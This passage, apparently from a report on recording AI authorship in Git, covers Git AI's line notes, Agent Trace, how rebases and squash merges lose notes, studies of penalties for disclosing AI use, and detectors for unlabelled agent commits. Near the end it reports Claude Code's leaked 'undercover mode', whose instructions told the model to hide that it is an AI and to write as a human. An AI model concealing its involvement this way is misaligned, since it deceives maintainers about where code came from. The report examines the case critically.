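These figures are all correct, but counting commits gives Codex's two-line repair the same weight as Claude Code's 70-line draft, and counting pull requests omits Priya's work. Counting lines is better, but the 10 edited lines are hard to attribute. Priya may have renamed a variable in each of them, which leaves the agent's work almost intact, or she may have changed the order of rounding and adding, which was the purpose of the fix.

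### How Git AI builds its record

Git AI began in July 2025 as a weekend project. Its developer wanted to know how much of their own code came from AI, according to the announcement of version 1.0. The dashboards in Cursor and Claude Code counted the lines that the agent inserted, and their totals were very different from the line counts GitHub showed for the same period. Agents insert many lines that they or the developer soon delete. In a sample report on the project's introductory page, *git-ai*, an agent generated 120 lines and 76 of them reached the commit.

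To follow lines from the agent to the commit, Git AI uses hooks, which are commands that an agent runs automatically before and after it does something. Before the agent edits a file, a hook saves a checkpoint, a small record of what has changed since the last one, and credits those changes to the human. After the edit, another checkpoint credits the new changes to the agent. The checkpoints stay on Priya's computer until she commits. According to Git AI's current description, it then combines them into a list of line ranges and attaches the list to the commit as a git note. For the first commit in the example, the note would look roughly like this:

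```
src/tax.py
  session_1 1-70
---
(for session_1: the agent, the model, Priya's name, a link to the session)
```

The commit message stays as Priya or the agent wrote it. The conversation with the agent stays out of Git, on her computer or in a store that the firm controls, partly to keep passwords and personal details out of the repository.

Line numbers change when somebody edits the file, and Git AI doesn't update old notes to match. Instead, it uses git blame, a standard Git command that finds the commit that last changed each line of a file and the line's number in that commit. If Priya later adds 20 lines at the top of the file, line 5 of Claude Code's draft becomes line 25. Blame still traces it to line 5 of the first commit, whose note credits that line to the agent's session. If she edits the line, blame traces it to her commit instead, and the line counts as hers. This method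 gives 74 per cent for the example.

The method needs Git AI on the computer where the agent works. Git AI's *Changelog* describes a fallback for agents that run elsewhere and commit under their own name. When a commit has no note, the fallback recognises known agents by email address or GitHub username. For those commits, the line-by-line record is a single commit label applied to every line.

### How accurate and how widely used it is

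Git AI does not guess from the style of the code whether an AI wrote it, a practice the project calls an "anti-pattern". Instead, the agents report their own edits, so the record is only as reliable as their reports. According to the changelog, Copilot's command-line tool renamed some of its internal tools, the Codex desktop app used a new naming scheme, and Cursor added a new editing tool. Each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated.

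The 1.0 design treated an edit as human if no agent reported it. Each unreported AI edit therefore lowered the AI share, and nothing in the note showed the mistake. Newer versions can mark a line as untracked, which is more accurate, but a manager reading a percentage may not ask how the untracked lines were counted.

The best accuracy test also comes from the project. In June 2026, svarlamov (2026), in *feat*, submitted a program that makes random edits, commits and rebases, then compares Git AI's attribution of every line with the expected result. It found several bugs. But according to the pull request, the test takes its expected results from the notes, and expects "untracked" for any line a note doesn't cover. It can therefore catch a line credited to the wrong author, but it would pass if a rebase had lost the record. It also can't measure how often real agents fail to report an edit,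 which would require comparing recordings of real sessions with the notes they produced.

Public signs of adoption are modest. ecosyste.ms' *git-ai-project/git-ai* recorded 1,884 stars on GitHub in May 2026, and Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* later showed about 2,900. The 1.0 announcement mentions helping companies with thousands of developers install Git AI but does not name them. At least one other program, tracevault_core's *gitai.rs*, can read Git AI's notes.

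OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026 (Four Signals, *Same mission, bigger stage*, 2026), and Git AI is now part of OpenAI. The project had advertised that its format tied nobody to one vendor, and its notes remain open to any program. However, Git AI also sells comparisons of how well different agents' code lasts, and OpenAI makes one of those agents. Git AI's page for Codex users recently offered metrics that "OpenAI explicitly doesn't ship".

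### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (version 0.1.0, January 2026) is a draft specification that defines what a record should contain and leaves the software to others. A record lists files, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the line ranges that came from each conversation. For each range, it can also include the model and a link to the conversation.

A record may also give each range a contributor type of human, AI, mixed or unknown. Priya's 10 edited lines could be labelled mixed, so a tool that used the format could report 74 AI lines, 10 mixed and 16 human. But the mixed type covers both human edits to AI code and AI edits to human code, in any proportion.

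The specification requires each record to have a timestamp but doesn't specify when a tool should make the record. It handles later edits much as Git AI does. To find out who wrote a line, a program uses blame to find the commit, looks up the record for that commit, and finds the range that includes the line. A range may also have a content hash, a short code calculated from its text, so that a program can recognise the block after somebody moves it to another file. Changing a single character normally changes the hash, so it doesn't help with code that has been edited.

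The draft doesn't define where to store records, and it expects different tools to try different ways of handling rebases and merges. The only fields a record must have are a version, an identifier, a timestamp and a list of files. The shortest valid example in the specification attributes lines 1 to 50 of a file to an AI but doesn't identify the commit, so once the file has changed, nobody can be sure which 50 lines the record refers to.

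Agent Trace's formal schema also requires a two-part version number, such as 1.0, but its example records use "0.1.0", so a strict checker would reject them. This is easy to fix while the specification is a draft. A more serious problem is that a tool can follow the specification perfectly and still lose every record the first time a developer rebases.

### Why a rebase loses git notes

Git identifies each commit by a code calculated from its contents, which include a reference to the commit before it. A rebase re-creates commits on top of a newer version of the main branch, so every re-created commit follows a different one and gets a new identifier. Suppose a colleague's change reaches the main branch first and Priya rebases her work to catch up. Her first commit changes like this:

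```
Before the rebase   7c20e4b   trailer: yes   note: src/tax.py 1-70
After the rebase    b83d95a   trailer: yes   note: none
```

Git copies the trailer to the new commit as part of the message. The note stays attached to 7c20e4b, which is no longer on her branch.

Notes can also fail to reach other people, because an ordinary push or fetch transfers branches but not notes. If Tom fetches Priya's branch, he gets her trailers but none of her notes. A guide on sharedcontext.ai, *using git notes for ai context*, lists settings to fix both problems. Two add notes to every fetch and push, and another specifies which notes Git should copy to rebased commits. Git doesn't copy settings along with a repository, so everybody on the team has to add them. The fetch and push settings are also risky because the guide writes them with a plus sign, which lets one version of the notes overwrite another.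 If Priya and Tom have both added notes since they last synchronised, whoever pushes second can erase the other's.

Copying a note unchanged works well if the note only records that AI helped, but it is less safe if the note records line numbers. If Priya settles a conflict during the rebase by adding three lines at the top of the file, every range in the copied note is three lines off. Git AI therefore recalculates the ranges after a rebase and writes new notes, usually within a tenth of a second. It also synchronises notes on push and fetch without extra settings. However, Git AI's support table lists renaming a file with Git's own move command as untracked, along with tools that rewrite a repository's history in bulk.

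Other designers have tried to avoid depending on commit identifiers. Agent Trace can use the change identifiers of Jujutsu, a newer version-control system, which stay the same through a rebase. An early draft by Morrison ties attribution to the tree hash, a code for all the files at one point in the history. A squash that produces the same files has the same tree hash, so the record still matches. But if a colleague's change has reached the main branch in the meantime, the files and the hash differ, and the record no longer matches. The Git Metadata Project proposes replacing notes with a more scalable metadata system, which the Git tool GitButler would use.

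### A squash merge of five commits

Tom now accepts Priya's pull request on GitHub. Three of its five commits have a co-author trailer, and we will assume that all five have Git AI notes. The proposed message depends on the project's settings. By default, GitHub uses the commit messages when there are several commits. The table shows what survives if Tom keeps the proposed message.

| How Tom merges | The three trailers | The Git AI notes |
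|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | All three stay on their commits | Stay on their commits |
| Rebase and merge | All three, on re-created commits | Lost unless something rebuilds them |
| Squash, title only | None | Lost unless something rebuilds them |
| Squash, title and description | None, but a notice in the description survives | Lost unless something rebuilds them |
| Squash, title and commit messages | All three as text, but Git doesn't treat them as trailers | Lost unless something rebuilds them |

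If a merge uses the pull request's title and description as the commit message, the "Generated with Claude Code" line that Claude Code adds to the description would enter the permanent history. A script that looks for co-author trailers would miss the line because it would be ordinary text.

The setting that keeps commit messages can leave labels where Git doesn't recognise them, because Git looks for trailers only at the very end of a message. In the combined message, the text of Priya's fifth commit comes last and has no trailer. A person can still read the three labels in the middle, but Git's trailer commands ignore them. If Codex had made the last commit, Git would have recognised its trailer and missed the other two.

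GitHub often fixes this for co-authors by collecting them from the branch and listing each once at the end of the message. Priya's commit would then have two trailers, one for Claude Code and one for Codex, but a reader couldn't tell that Claude Code wrote five times as many lines. GitHub doesn't collect Assisted-by tags this way.

Counts of AI work also depend on the merge method. Before the merge, 60 per cent of Priya's commits had a label. A squash leaves her with one commit, which either has a label or doesn't, so the rate becomes 100 or 0 per cent. A count of the lines in labelled commits would be 100 or 0, when the correct count is 74 or 84.

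The notes are lost because GitHub creates the new commits on its own servers, which don't run Git AI. The merge buttons on GitLab and Bitbucket have the same problem, according to Git AI's *CI Workflows*. Its remedy is an automatic job that starts when a pull request closes, checks that it was merged, and rebuilds the notes for the new commit. Another version of *CI Workflows* says the job installs Git AI each time it runs and needs permission to write to the repository. Without the job, a firm will lose the notes when it merges code on these platforms, even if every laptop has Git AI installed.

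Another line-tracking tool, whogitit, has the same limitation. Its manual suggests ordinary merges instead of squashing, which would keep the notes but lose the tidy history that many projects squash for. Its pull request summaries do show "commits without attribution", so a reviewer can see that a contributor may not have the tool.

### Nobody has measured the loss

No one seems to have published a measurement of how many AI labels are lost in merging. According to Git AI's changelog, several teams found that squash merges, pull requests from forks, and rebased branches dropped or misplaced notes, but the changelog gives no rate. The project has since fixed the cases it traced.

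A measurement should be possible, because GitHub keeps a pull request's original commits after a squash. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used such commits when it analysed the repository of OpenAI's Codex. The project squashes every pull request, so each of the 7,524 it merged from April 2025 to June 2026 became one commit on the main branch. Epoch took the code changes from a local copy of the repository, but had to get each original commit's author and date from GitHub's servers.

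Someone could compare the trailers on the original commits with those on the squashed commits, for a few thousand pull requests across many projects. The result would show how far counts like the package scan fall short of the number of labels that tools wrote. The comparison would miss agents that never labelled their work, and it would only be possible where the original commits are still on GitHub. Until somebody does this, the size of the loss is a guess, and it probably varies a great deal between projects.

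### What the detail is good for

The best argument for line records is that they help people find the cause of a fault. If the invoices go wrong again next March, Priya can look up the faulty line, find the session that produced it, and read what she asked for. A squashed commit would give her only 100 lines and perhaps two tool names. Git AI also lets her coding agent look up the old conversation, so it can explain why the code avoids a particular library instead of guessing from the code.

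Line records also narrow the searches that some kernel developers had in mind. If a court ruled against the model behind Codex, the firm would have to rewrite 14 lines, whereas with only commit labels it might have to examine the whole pull request. con/serve's *Git AI*, written with research software in mind, discusses whether records like these could support authorship claims in scientific publications. The records could show that an agent produced part of an analysis, but they would be weaker evidence that a person wrote the rest.

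Both uses depend on the faulty line still being there. If an agent breaks a program by deleting the line that rounds the total, no line range can point to the missing line. Git AI's 1.0 notes listed the positions of removed lines, but the later example note gives only the number of deletions per session. Agent Trace counts a deletion as a contribution, but its ranges describe lines present in the recorded version. For this kind of bug, Priya would be better off with a commit label, since the commit contains the deletion.

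Line records are also less exact than they look. If Priya dictates a formula word for word and the agent types it, the line is recorded as the agent's, but if she types in a suggestion from a chat window herself, it is recorded as hers. An agent that runs a formatting program may alter hundreds of lines it didn't write, and the tool needs a rule for attributing them. Git AI's earlier sample report counted mixed lines separately. The sample report in a later version of *git-ai* has no such count and divides 104 added lines into 28 human and 76 AI. The new figures are easier to read, but they leave out the doubtful lines, which a reader most needs to know about.

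The burden falls mostly on whoever runs the system. Every developer needs the tool, every repository needs the merge job, and each new version of a coding agent may break the hooks. One of Git AI 1.0's stated goals was to have no background process, but later versions run one. On repositories that receive about 1,000 commits an hour, some developers' notes failed to upload because too many people were writing to the same place. Git AI's solution is to store the notes on a separate server, which works at that scale, but the records are no longer stored with the code.

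Line-by-line records are probably not worth the trouble for an open-source project, which can't install software on strangers' computers. Matplotlib's maintainers wanted to know whether a human understood the change, and they would have learned little about that from a list of line numbers. A company that owns its developers' laptops can install the software much more easily, but it could also use the records against the developers.

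Git AI's paid product lets a manager import the firm's organisation chart and see a team's AI use, along with Codex spending by team and by individual. Only the person who held a conversation with an agent can read the raw transcript, and engineers can't see other people's figures by altering a web address. But a manager could still rank staff by the share of their code that AI wrote, or by what their agents cost, and neither is a good measure of anyone's work. Priya's 16 lines in the example include the comments that explain the fix, and her 10 edits may be what made it correct.

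A firm that only wants to trace faults can leave the dashboards off. Git AI's setup guide explains how to install the tool so that it sends nothing to the company behind it and keeps the records in git notes. Each note still lists the developer's name and email address beside the agent's line ranges, so anyone who can read the repository could work out the same rankings with a short script.

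## What disclosure costs the person who discloses

Git AI's notes would let a manager rank Priya by how much of her code an agent wrote. An ordinary co-author line reveals much less, but Tom may still think less of her when he sees one. Several research teams have run experiments on this, some with office work and some with code, and the results depend heavily on who is judging and what disclosure is compared with.

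### Trust in people who admit using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran the best-known experiments. In all thirteen, which had more than 5,000 participants in total, disclosing AI use reduced trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three examples. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it.

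Trust fell even when people explained that AI had only proofread their work, or that a human had reviewed what the AI produced. It also fell among participants who used AI often. According to the researchers' summary, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), a positive view of technology made the drop only slightly smaller. Schilke and Reimann think people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so they see work as less legitimate when AI did part of it.

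These figures compare disclosure with silence. Disclosure looks much better compared with being found out, because trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector. Priya therefore does best if she uses an agent, keeps quiet and never gets caught, and worst if somebody exposes her.

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman tested something closer to exposure, using workplace email. According to Dolan (2025), in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, they showed 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States one of eight versions of a message congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The versions differed in whether the participant or their supervisor had sent the message, and in how much of it an AI had written. CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails?* reports that 83 per cent thought the supervisor was sincere when AI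 had helped a little, compared with 40 to 52 per cent when it had helped a lot.

The supervisors in these scenarios did not disclose their use of AI. According to USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, the researchers highlighted the AI passages, so the experiment measured how employees react once they know. It compared heavy AI help with light help, not AI with no AI, and light editing barely hurt employees' opinion of the supervisor. A co-author line doesn't record the amount of help, so a reader who assumes the worst will judge someone who had one typo corrected as if the AI had done everything.

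Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, measured how much people will pay to punish AI users. One group counted emojis in five pictures for a bonus of £1, and some of them could get the right answer from an LLM by pressing a button. Then 491 people in the UK received 40p each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the bonus of someone in the first group. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence. They knew either how often that person had actually used the LLM or how often the person reported using it. The table shows the average share of the bonus they destroyed.

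| Pictures counted with the LLM | Actual use known | Self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

People who reported never using the LLM lost slightly more than people whose records showed they had never used it, presumably because some participants didn't believe the reports. Heavy users lost slightly less if they had admitted it. Both differences are small compared with the effect of using the LLM at all. Participants who reported their own use had to give some number, so the experiment can't show how much people lose by leaving a label out. The task, counting emojis, also has no value except as effort, and people may be more forgiving when AI helps to fix somebody's invoices.

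Detailed disclosures may reduce trust more than short ones. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a small study of 40 news readers, participants trusted articles less when a detailed note described how the newsroom had used AI, but a one-line note had no such effect. If code reviewers react the same way, they would trust contributors less after reading the detailed comments that some kernel developers wanted than after reading a bare "Assisted-by: LLM".

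### Reviewing code with and without a label

Gai, Hou and Tu ran the experiment closest to Priya's situation. In it, 1,026 participants, half of them women, reviewed identical Python code (Dataconomy, *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, 2025). Those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 per cent lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, according to *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025).

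Nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools themselves. Measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, the penalty was 0.46 among these reviewers and 0.02 among those who had adopted the tools. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Only 41 per cent of the engineers at the company, a large Chinese technology firm, had adopted AI tools.

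If that explanation is right, the penalty should disappear where nearly everybody uses AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, tested this with 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8 per cent of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, each with a fictional author and job title. The researchers randomly varied whether each commit message stated that AI had assisted with the code or that no AI had been involved.

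They found no penalty for the AI label. The gap in perceived competence was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero, and the results ruled out a penalty as large as the one in China. But reviewers rated the same code and its author lower when the author's job title was junior engineer, and the effect on perceived competence was about five times as large as the AI label's.

The researchers may have missed a penalty because they never checked whether the engineers had read the sentence about AI. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the author had disclosed using it, compared with 7 of 236 when the author had denied using it. Some engineers clearly noticed, but others may not have. The researchers also compared disclosure with a denial instead of with silence. Niszczota and Grützner's participants were a little suspicious of denials. If these engineers were too,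 disclosure would look better here than it would against an ordinary commit message that doesn't mention AI. Four of the seven researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Still, the result agrees with what Gai and colleagues found among AI users in a different company, so it is probably right for workplaces like these.

The Microsoft experiment's result may not hold for agents that work alone. Butler and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues, from before LLMs, in which engineers rejected patches more often when the patches carried a machine's name instead of a human's. The machine was presented as working without human help. A commit that lists Copilot as its author seems closer to that case than a sentence disclosing AI assistance does. The Microsoft experiment also did not test co-author trailers, which reviewers may interpret differently from both.

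A label can also make an author wait longer for a review. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed Python code. Humans had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a section with the label, and others saw the same section without it. The label made no real difference for a simple section, but reviewers looked at a more complicated 25-line section for about 15 seconds (60 per cent) longer when it was labelled.

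Reviewers didn't read the labelled code more closely, though. The distance the eye jumps between one point and the next, which shrinks when people read line by line, was the same with and without the label. Reviewers who said they had been more thorough had mostly just taken longer. One game developer said that strange code by a human probably has a reason behind it, whereas strange code by an AI just looks strange. The researchers didn't count the faults that reviewers found, so it's unclear whether the extra time was useful.

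Greg Kroah-Hartman used the kernel's tag to decide how to review a patch. For maintainers like him, the purpose of a label is to prompt closer attention. That attention puts the contributor at a disadvantage because the patch may take longer to get through, and no design can prevent this without removing the label's main use.

### Comments, merges and rejections on GitHub

The largest field study of whether any of this happens in real projects is hard to interpret. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) covers 14,300 commits made between 2023 and 2025 in 7,393 repositories. Explicit credit to an AI, with wording such as "generated by", appeared in 80.5 per cent of the commits involving Claude and 9.0 per cent of those involving GitHub Copilot. Among commits that belonged to pull requests, those with explicit credit got 21 per cent more comments, and a higher share of the comments were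 questions (38 per cent against 31). The tone of the comments was close to neutral for both groups.

Kraishan concludes that communities respond with curiosity rather than hostility, and that developers disclose strategically. The sample can't support either conclusion, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools. The search would have missed a developer who used Claude and deleted the label. It is also why 95.2 per cent of the commits mention an AI tool, so that figure doesn't measure how many developers use AI.

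The comparison group is therefore 2,897 pull requests that mention an AI tool for some other reason, such as "Adding Copilot support", rather than pull requests from people who kept quiet about using one. Only 311 give explicit credit. A change that adds a Copilot feature probably attracts different questions from one that fixes a bug with Claude's help, whatever the label. Similarly, the 9 per cent figure is the share of commits mentioning Copilot that credit it, and most of the rest are about Copilot as a product, so it doesn't measure how many Copilot users disclose.

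Kraishan's study also has smaller faults. It measured tone by counting positive and negative words, and the negative list included "bug" and "broken", which reviewers routinely use without hostility. Kraishan reports keeping only projects with at least 100 stars, but lists 92.8 per cent of the commits as coming from projects with fewer. The study is good evidence that explicitly crediting AI doesn't usually provoke a furious reply, but very weak evidence on whether a contributor would have done better by saying nothing.

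Merge rates are a more direct measure. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that pull requests by humans alone were merged more often overall than those with an AI co-author. Among people who had already written the most code in the area they were changing, maintainers merged 89.7 per cent of human-only requests and 73.2 per cent of those with an AI co-author. But among people who had written none of it, the rates were 78.4 per cent for human-only requests and 84.8 per cent for those with an AI co-author.

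Newcomers did better, which suggests maintainers were not simply marking people down for the label. If they were, newcomers should suffer most, since they have no reputation to make up for it. But the labels were not random. Established developers may give agents their most experimental work, while newcomers with an agent may pick small, safe fixes. Undisclosed AI use also counts as human work in this comparison.

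Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects and found 1,786 pull requests, in 76 projects, that maintainers had marked as AI slop. Maintainers merged only eleven of them. Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9 per cent of cases, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6 per cent.

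Not disclosing evidently didn't protect the other 84.5 per cent. Maintainers most often gave no reason for marking a request as slop. In 117 cases the only reason was that it looked AI-generated, and bots gave the same reason in another 54. An AI signature on a commit or in the code was a stated reason in only seven. Breaches of a project's AI policy were mentioned 141 times, but that includes failing to disclose AI use as well as using AI where the project didn't allow it.

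These numbers can't show whether disclosure makes rejection more likely, because that would require comparing how often the same projects accept disclosed and undisclosed AI contributions, and nobody can count the undisclosed ones. They suggest that maintainers who are angry about slop are usually reacting to the code, the description or the account, and seldom to a label.

### Bans, and a check that removes the label

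Some projects ban or restrict AI-generated contributions, so labelling one honestly can get it rejected. Gentoo, a version of Linux that users largely compile for themselves, has banned contributions made with AI language tools since 2024. NetBSD, a free operating system, presumes that code from an LLM has copyright problems and requires its core team's written approval before anyone commits it. Raskin and colleagues mention two more bans. Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, doesn't allow generative AI at all, and Codeberg, a website that hosts software projects, recently changed its terms of service to prohibit LLM-generated contributions.

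Contributors who follow these rules don't use AI, or at NetBSD ask first, so they have nothing to label. Those who break the rules would get their work rejected if they labelled it, so hardly any of them will. The absence of labels in a project with a ban is therefore no evidence that the ban works.

ComfyUI, a free program for generating images with AI models, rejects commits that credit a coding agent as co-author, but contributors can resubmit the same code without the credit. On 16 March 2026, Byrne (2026) added an automatic check that scans every commit in a pull request for co-author trailers from known coding agents, including Claude, Cursor, Copilot, Codex, Devin and Gemini. If the check finds one, it fails and shows the contributor how to rewrite the commits without the trailer.

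Byrne describes what the check does but gives no reason for it. The most likely reasons are ones raised elsewhere, either the kernel developers' complaint that tool names are free advertising or a view that only people should count as authors. Whatever the reason, the check makes contributors delete accurate records. It looks only for co-author trailers, so a contributor could still disclose AI use in the pull request's description or with an Assisted-by tag. But someone who has just had to remove a label from every commit may not want to add another. Anyone who later counts co-author lines in ComfyUI's history will find fewer than the tools wrote, and could easily conclude that its contributors avoid coding agents.

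The lead of GZDoom, a program for playing the 1993 game Doom and the many games that fans have built from it, probably lost more by concealing AI use than by disclosing it. In October 2025 a group of the project's developers left to start their own version, UZDoom, after learning that the lead had added AI-generated code without disclosing it. They also objected to the code itself, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. A label might have started the same argument, only earlier and about less code. Still, the lead's loss of collaborators fits Schilke and Reimann's questionnaire result that exposure damages trust more than disclosure does.

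### Who would add a label?

Let *d* be the harm to Priya from disclosing, *e* the harm from being exposed, and *p* the chance that somebody exposes her if she keeps quiet. Silence then does her *p* × *e* of harm on average, which is less than *d* whenever *p* is smaller than *d*/*e*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label would lose her 16 points of Tom's trust and getting caught would lose her 40. Silence then does her less harm on average if the chance of getting caught is below 40 per cent.

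With most coding tools that chance is very low, because she can deny using AI if Tom asks. Vlastimil Babka pointed this out when he argued that the kernel's tag penalised the honest. Researchers preparing papers are in a similar position. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), participants often described disclosure as an honour system, and one asked how anybody would catch a person who used AI and didn't say so. Some preferred to write vague statements, or to disclose only substantial use, because they worried about how readers would see them.

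The calculation leaves out some things that favour disclosure. Many people dislike deceiving their colleagues, regardless of the consequences for themselves. If one undisclosed use of AI is discovered, people may also doubt all of Priya's earlier work, which makes *e* larger than the damage from a single commit. Staying silent can also get work rejected where maintainers turn away whatever looks AI-generated to them, although this also happens to careful people who never used AI. A project can make disclosure more attractive by rewarding it, as Terraform does by offering faster processing to agents that identify themselves.

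Even so, the incentive should produce few labels, mostly from people who lose little by adding one. The Microsoft engineers, who rated their comfort with disclosing AI help in writing code at 6.17 out of 7, are an example. Maintainers are probably another, since nobody can turn down their work. In the project where Li and colleagues found disclosures on half of all commits, a single maintainer had written nearly all of them.

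Counts of labelled commits have risen mainly because more people used Claude Code, which adds its line by default, so the rise is weak evidence against this. Kraishan's figures support this explanation, although the sample has flaws. The share of commits with explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40 per cent in late 2025, which Kraishan attributes to changing norms. But the share of Claude commits with explicit credit showed no trend, and the share for Copilot rose only to 7.4 per cent. If neither tool's users changed their habits much, most of the increase must have come from Claude commits making up more of the sample.

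Labelling rates are low where people have to add the label by hand, as with the kernel's tag or the Python projects' templates. That is what we would expect if people have an incentive not to disclose, but the rates must also be low partly because people forget and because some changes are made without AI.

A default can last a long time even when people have an incentive to change it, because most people won't look for a setting to avoid a small or uncertain penalty. A clear penalty, such as a pull request failing ComfyUI's check, gives someone a good reason to turn the co-author line off permanently. In recent versions of Claude Code, that takes one line in a settings file. The same setting would also remove the label from work they send to projects that want it.

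The labels therefore depend more on a few companies' choices than on developers' honesty. If Anthropic turned off Claude Code's co-author line by default, as Microsoft did in VS Code, most new labels of this kind would probably disappear within weeks, even if no developer decided to hide anything.

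## Unlabelled agent commits and the attempts to detect them

Anthropic leaves Claude Code's co-author line on by default for its customers, but the version it built for its own staff removed the line when they worked in public repositories. Outsiders learned this by accident, after Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on 30 March 2026 with a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the file and published more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic soon withdrew the release, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies. One of the source files set up the feature that removed the line, called undercover mode.

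### What undercover mode did

A copy of that file, published as *source dump of claude code*, contains the instructions that the tool gave the model. Some protect company secrets by telling the model not to mention the codenames of unreleased models, future version numbers, internal projects or Slack channels. Others hide the AI's involvement by banning "any mention that you are an AI" and "Co-Authored-By lines or any other attribution" from commit messages and pull requests, and by telling the model to write "as a human developer would".

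The mode didn't rely only on the model following these instructions. According to finisky's *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, the code that normally writes the trailer returned nothing while the mode was on, regardless of the employee's settings. The system prompt also left out the model's name. The mode was on everywhere except in a list of Anthropic's private repositories, which finisky puts at roughly twenty to thirty entries. Employees could force it on but not off. The public version of Claude Code doesn't contain the feature, although customers can turn off trailers in the settings.

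According to a comment at the top of the file, the mode "guards against model codename leaks". An employee testing an unreleased model could easily publish its name in a commit, and nobody can reliably retract what has entered a public Git history. By comparison, finisky treats an unnecessarily missing label as a minor inconvenience. The developer AkitaOnRails (2026) also describes the mode as a way to stop the AI from accidentally revealing internal information.

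That reason doesn't explain why the model had to hide that it was an AI. A line crediting "Claude" would have revealed nothing, because the same line already appears on millions of public commits by Anthropic's customers. According to finisky, the ordinary trailer code replaces the name of an unrecognised model with a public one, so Anthropic already had a safe way to label this work. A blanket ban may have been simpler to write and harder to get wrong, but it protects Anthropic from leaked codenames in a way that harms the maintainers who receive unlabelled commits.

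Critics considered the mode deceptive. On Hacker News, mzajc disputed the claim that it only hid internal information and quoted the lines banning any mention of AI. In *banning all Anthropic employees*, the free-software developer joeyh accused Anthropic of making tools that "explicitly lie about the origin of patches". joeyh argued that any project requiring a Developer Certificate of Origin, the statement behind the kernel's Signed-off-by line, should refuse contributions from all the company's employees.

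The certificate is a weak basis for that argument because it doesn't require anyone to list their tools. Projects with a disclosure rule have a stronger case. The Linux kernel project was asking contributors for an Assisted-by tag at the time, so an Anthropic employee who sent it a patch would have had to add the tag by hand, against the instructions built into their own tool.

In its statement to the press, Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and did not address undercover mode. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that the mode may have let Anthropic test advanced models and work with unannounced partners without revealing them, which fits the comment in the code. The leaked code can't show how many commits employees made this way. These commits probably make little difference to the overall counts, because the mode was only for staff,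 but the maintainers who accepted them had no way to know that they came from an agent.

### A test on 7.8 million commits

If an agent's commit has no label in the usual place, a maintainer or researcher can still look for other traces, including labels elsewhere in the commit. Khosravani and Mockus found 25,215 commits by 355 developers whose names in the author field ended with "(aider)", after the coding tool Aider. A search for trailers alone would miss these commits. If there are no such traces, the only evidence is the change itself and how its message is written.

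In *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues tested how well software can recognise an agent's commit from that evidence. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub projects and used labels to identify the ones made by agents. For Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules, the label was the agent's own account, and for Claude Code it was the co-author line. They left out Codex because these rules don't identify its commits. After removing commits by known bots, they counted the rest as human.

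They then masked the labels by deleting attribution lines, notices and links to the tools, and replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning one project's habits. The main test used 2,704,768 commits from June 2025 to August 2026, of which agents had made 5.9 per cent.

The best detector on that test, TF-IDF, weights each word in a commit by how often it appears there and how rare it is elsewhere. Its AUC was 0.859, which means that, given one random agent commit and one random human commit, it would score the agent's higher about 86% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time.

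Tom, however, gets a long series of commits rather than pairs. Most are by humans, and he has to choose a score above which he treats a commit as an agent's. At the threshold the researchers selected, the detector had a recall of 49.7 per cent, so it flagged about half of the agents' commits. Its precision was 33.2 per cent, so about two in three flagged commits were by humans.

### Why most of the flagged commits were human

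Suppose Priya's firm has 10,000 commits and agents made 590 of them, the same 5.9 per cent. The detector flags 293 of the agents' commits. At 33.2 per cent precision, it also flags about 590 of the 9,410 human commits. That is only 6.3 per cent of the human commits, but because there are sixteen times as many of them as agent commits, the detector flags more human commits than agent ones.

The table applies the same two rates, 49.7 and 6.3 per cent, to firms where agents are rarer or more common.

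| Agents' share of 10,000 commits | Agent commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 621 | 7% |
| 5.9% | 293 | 590 | 33% |
| 50% | 2,485 | 313 | 89% |

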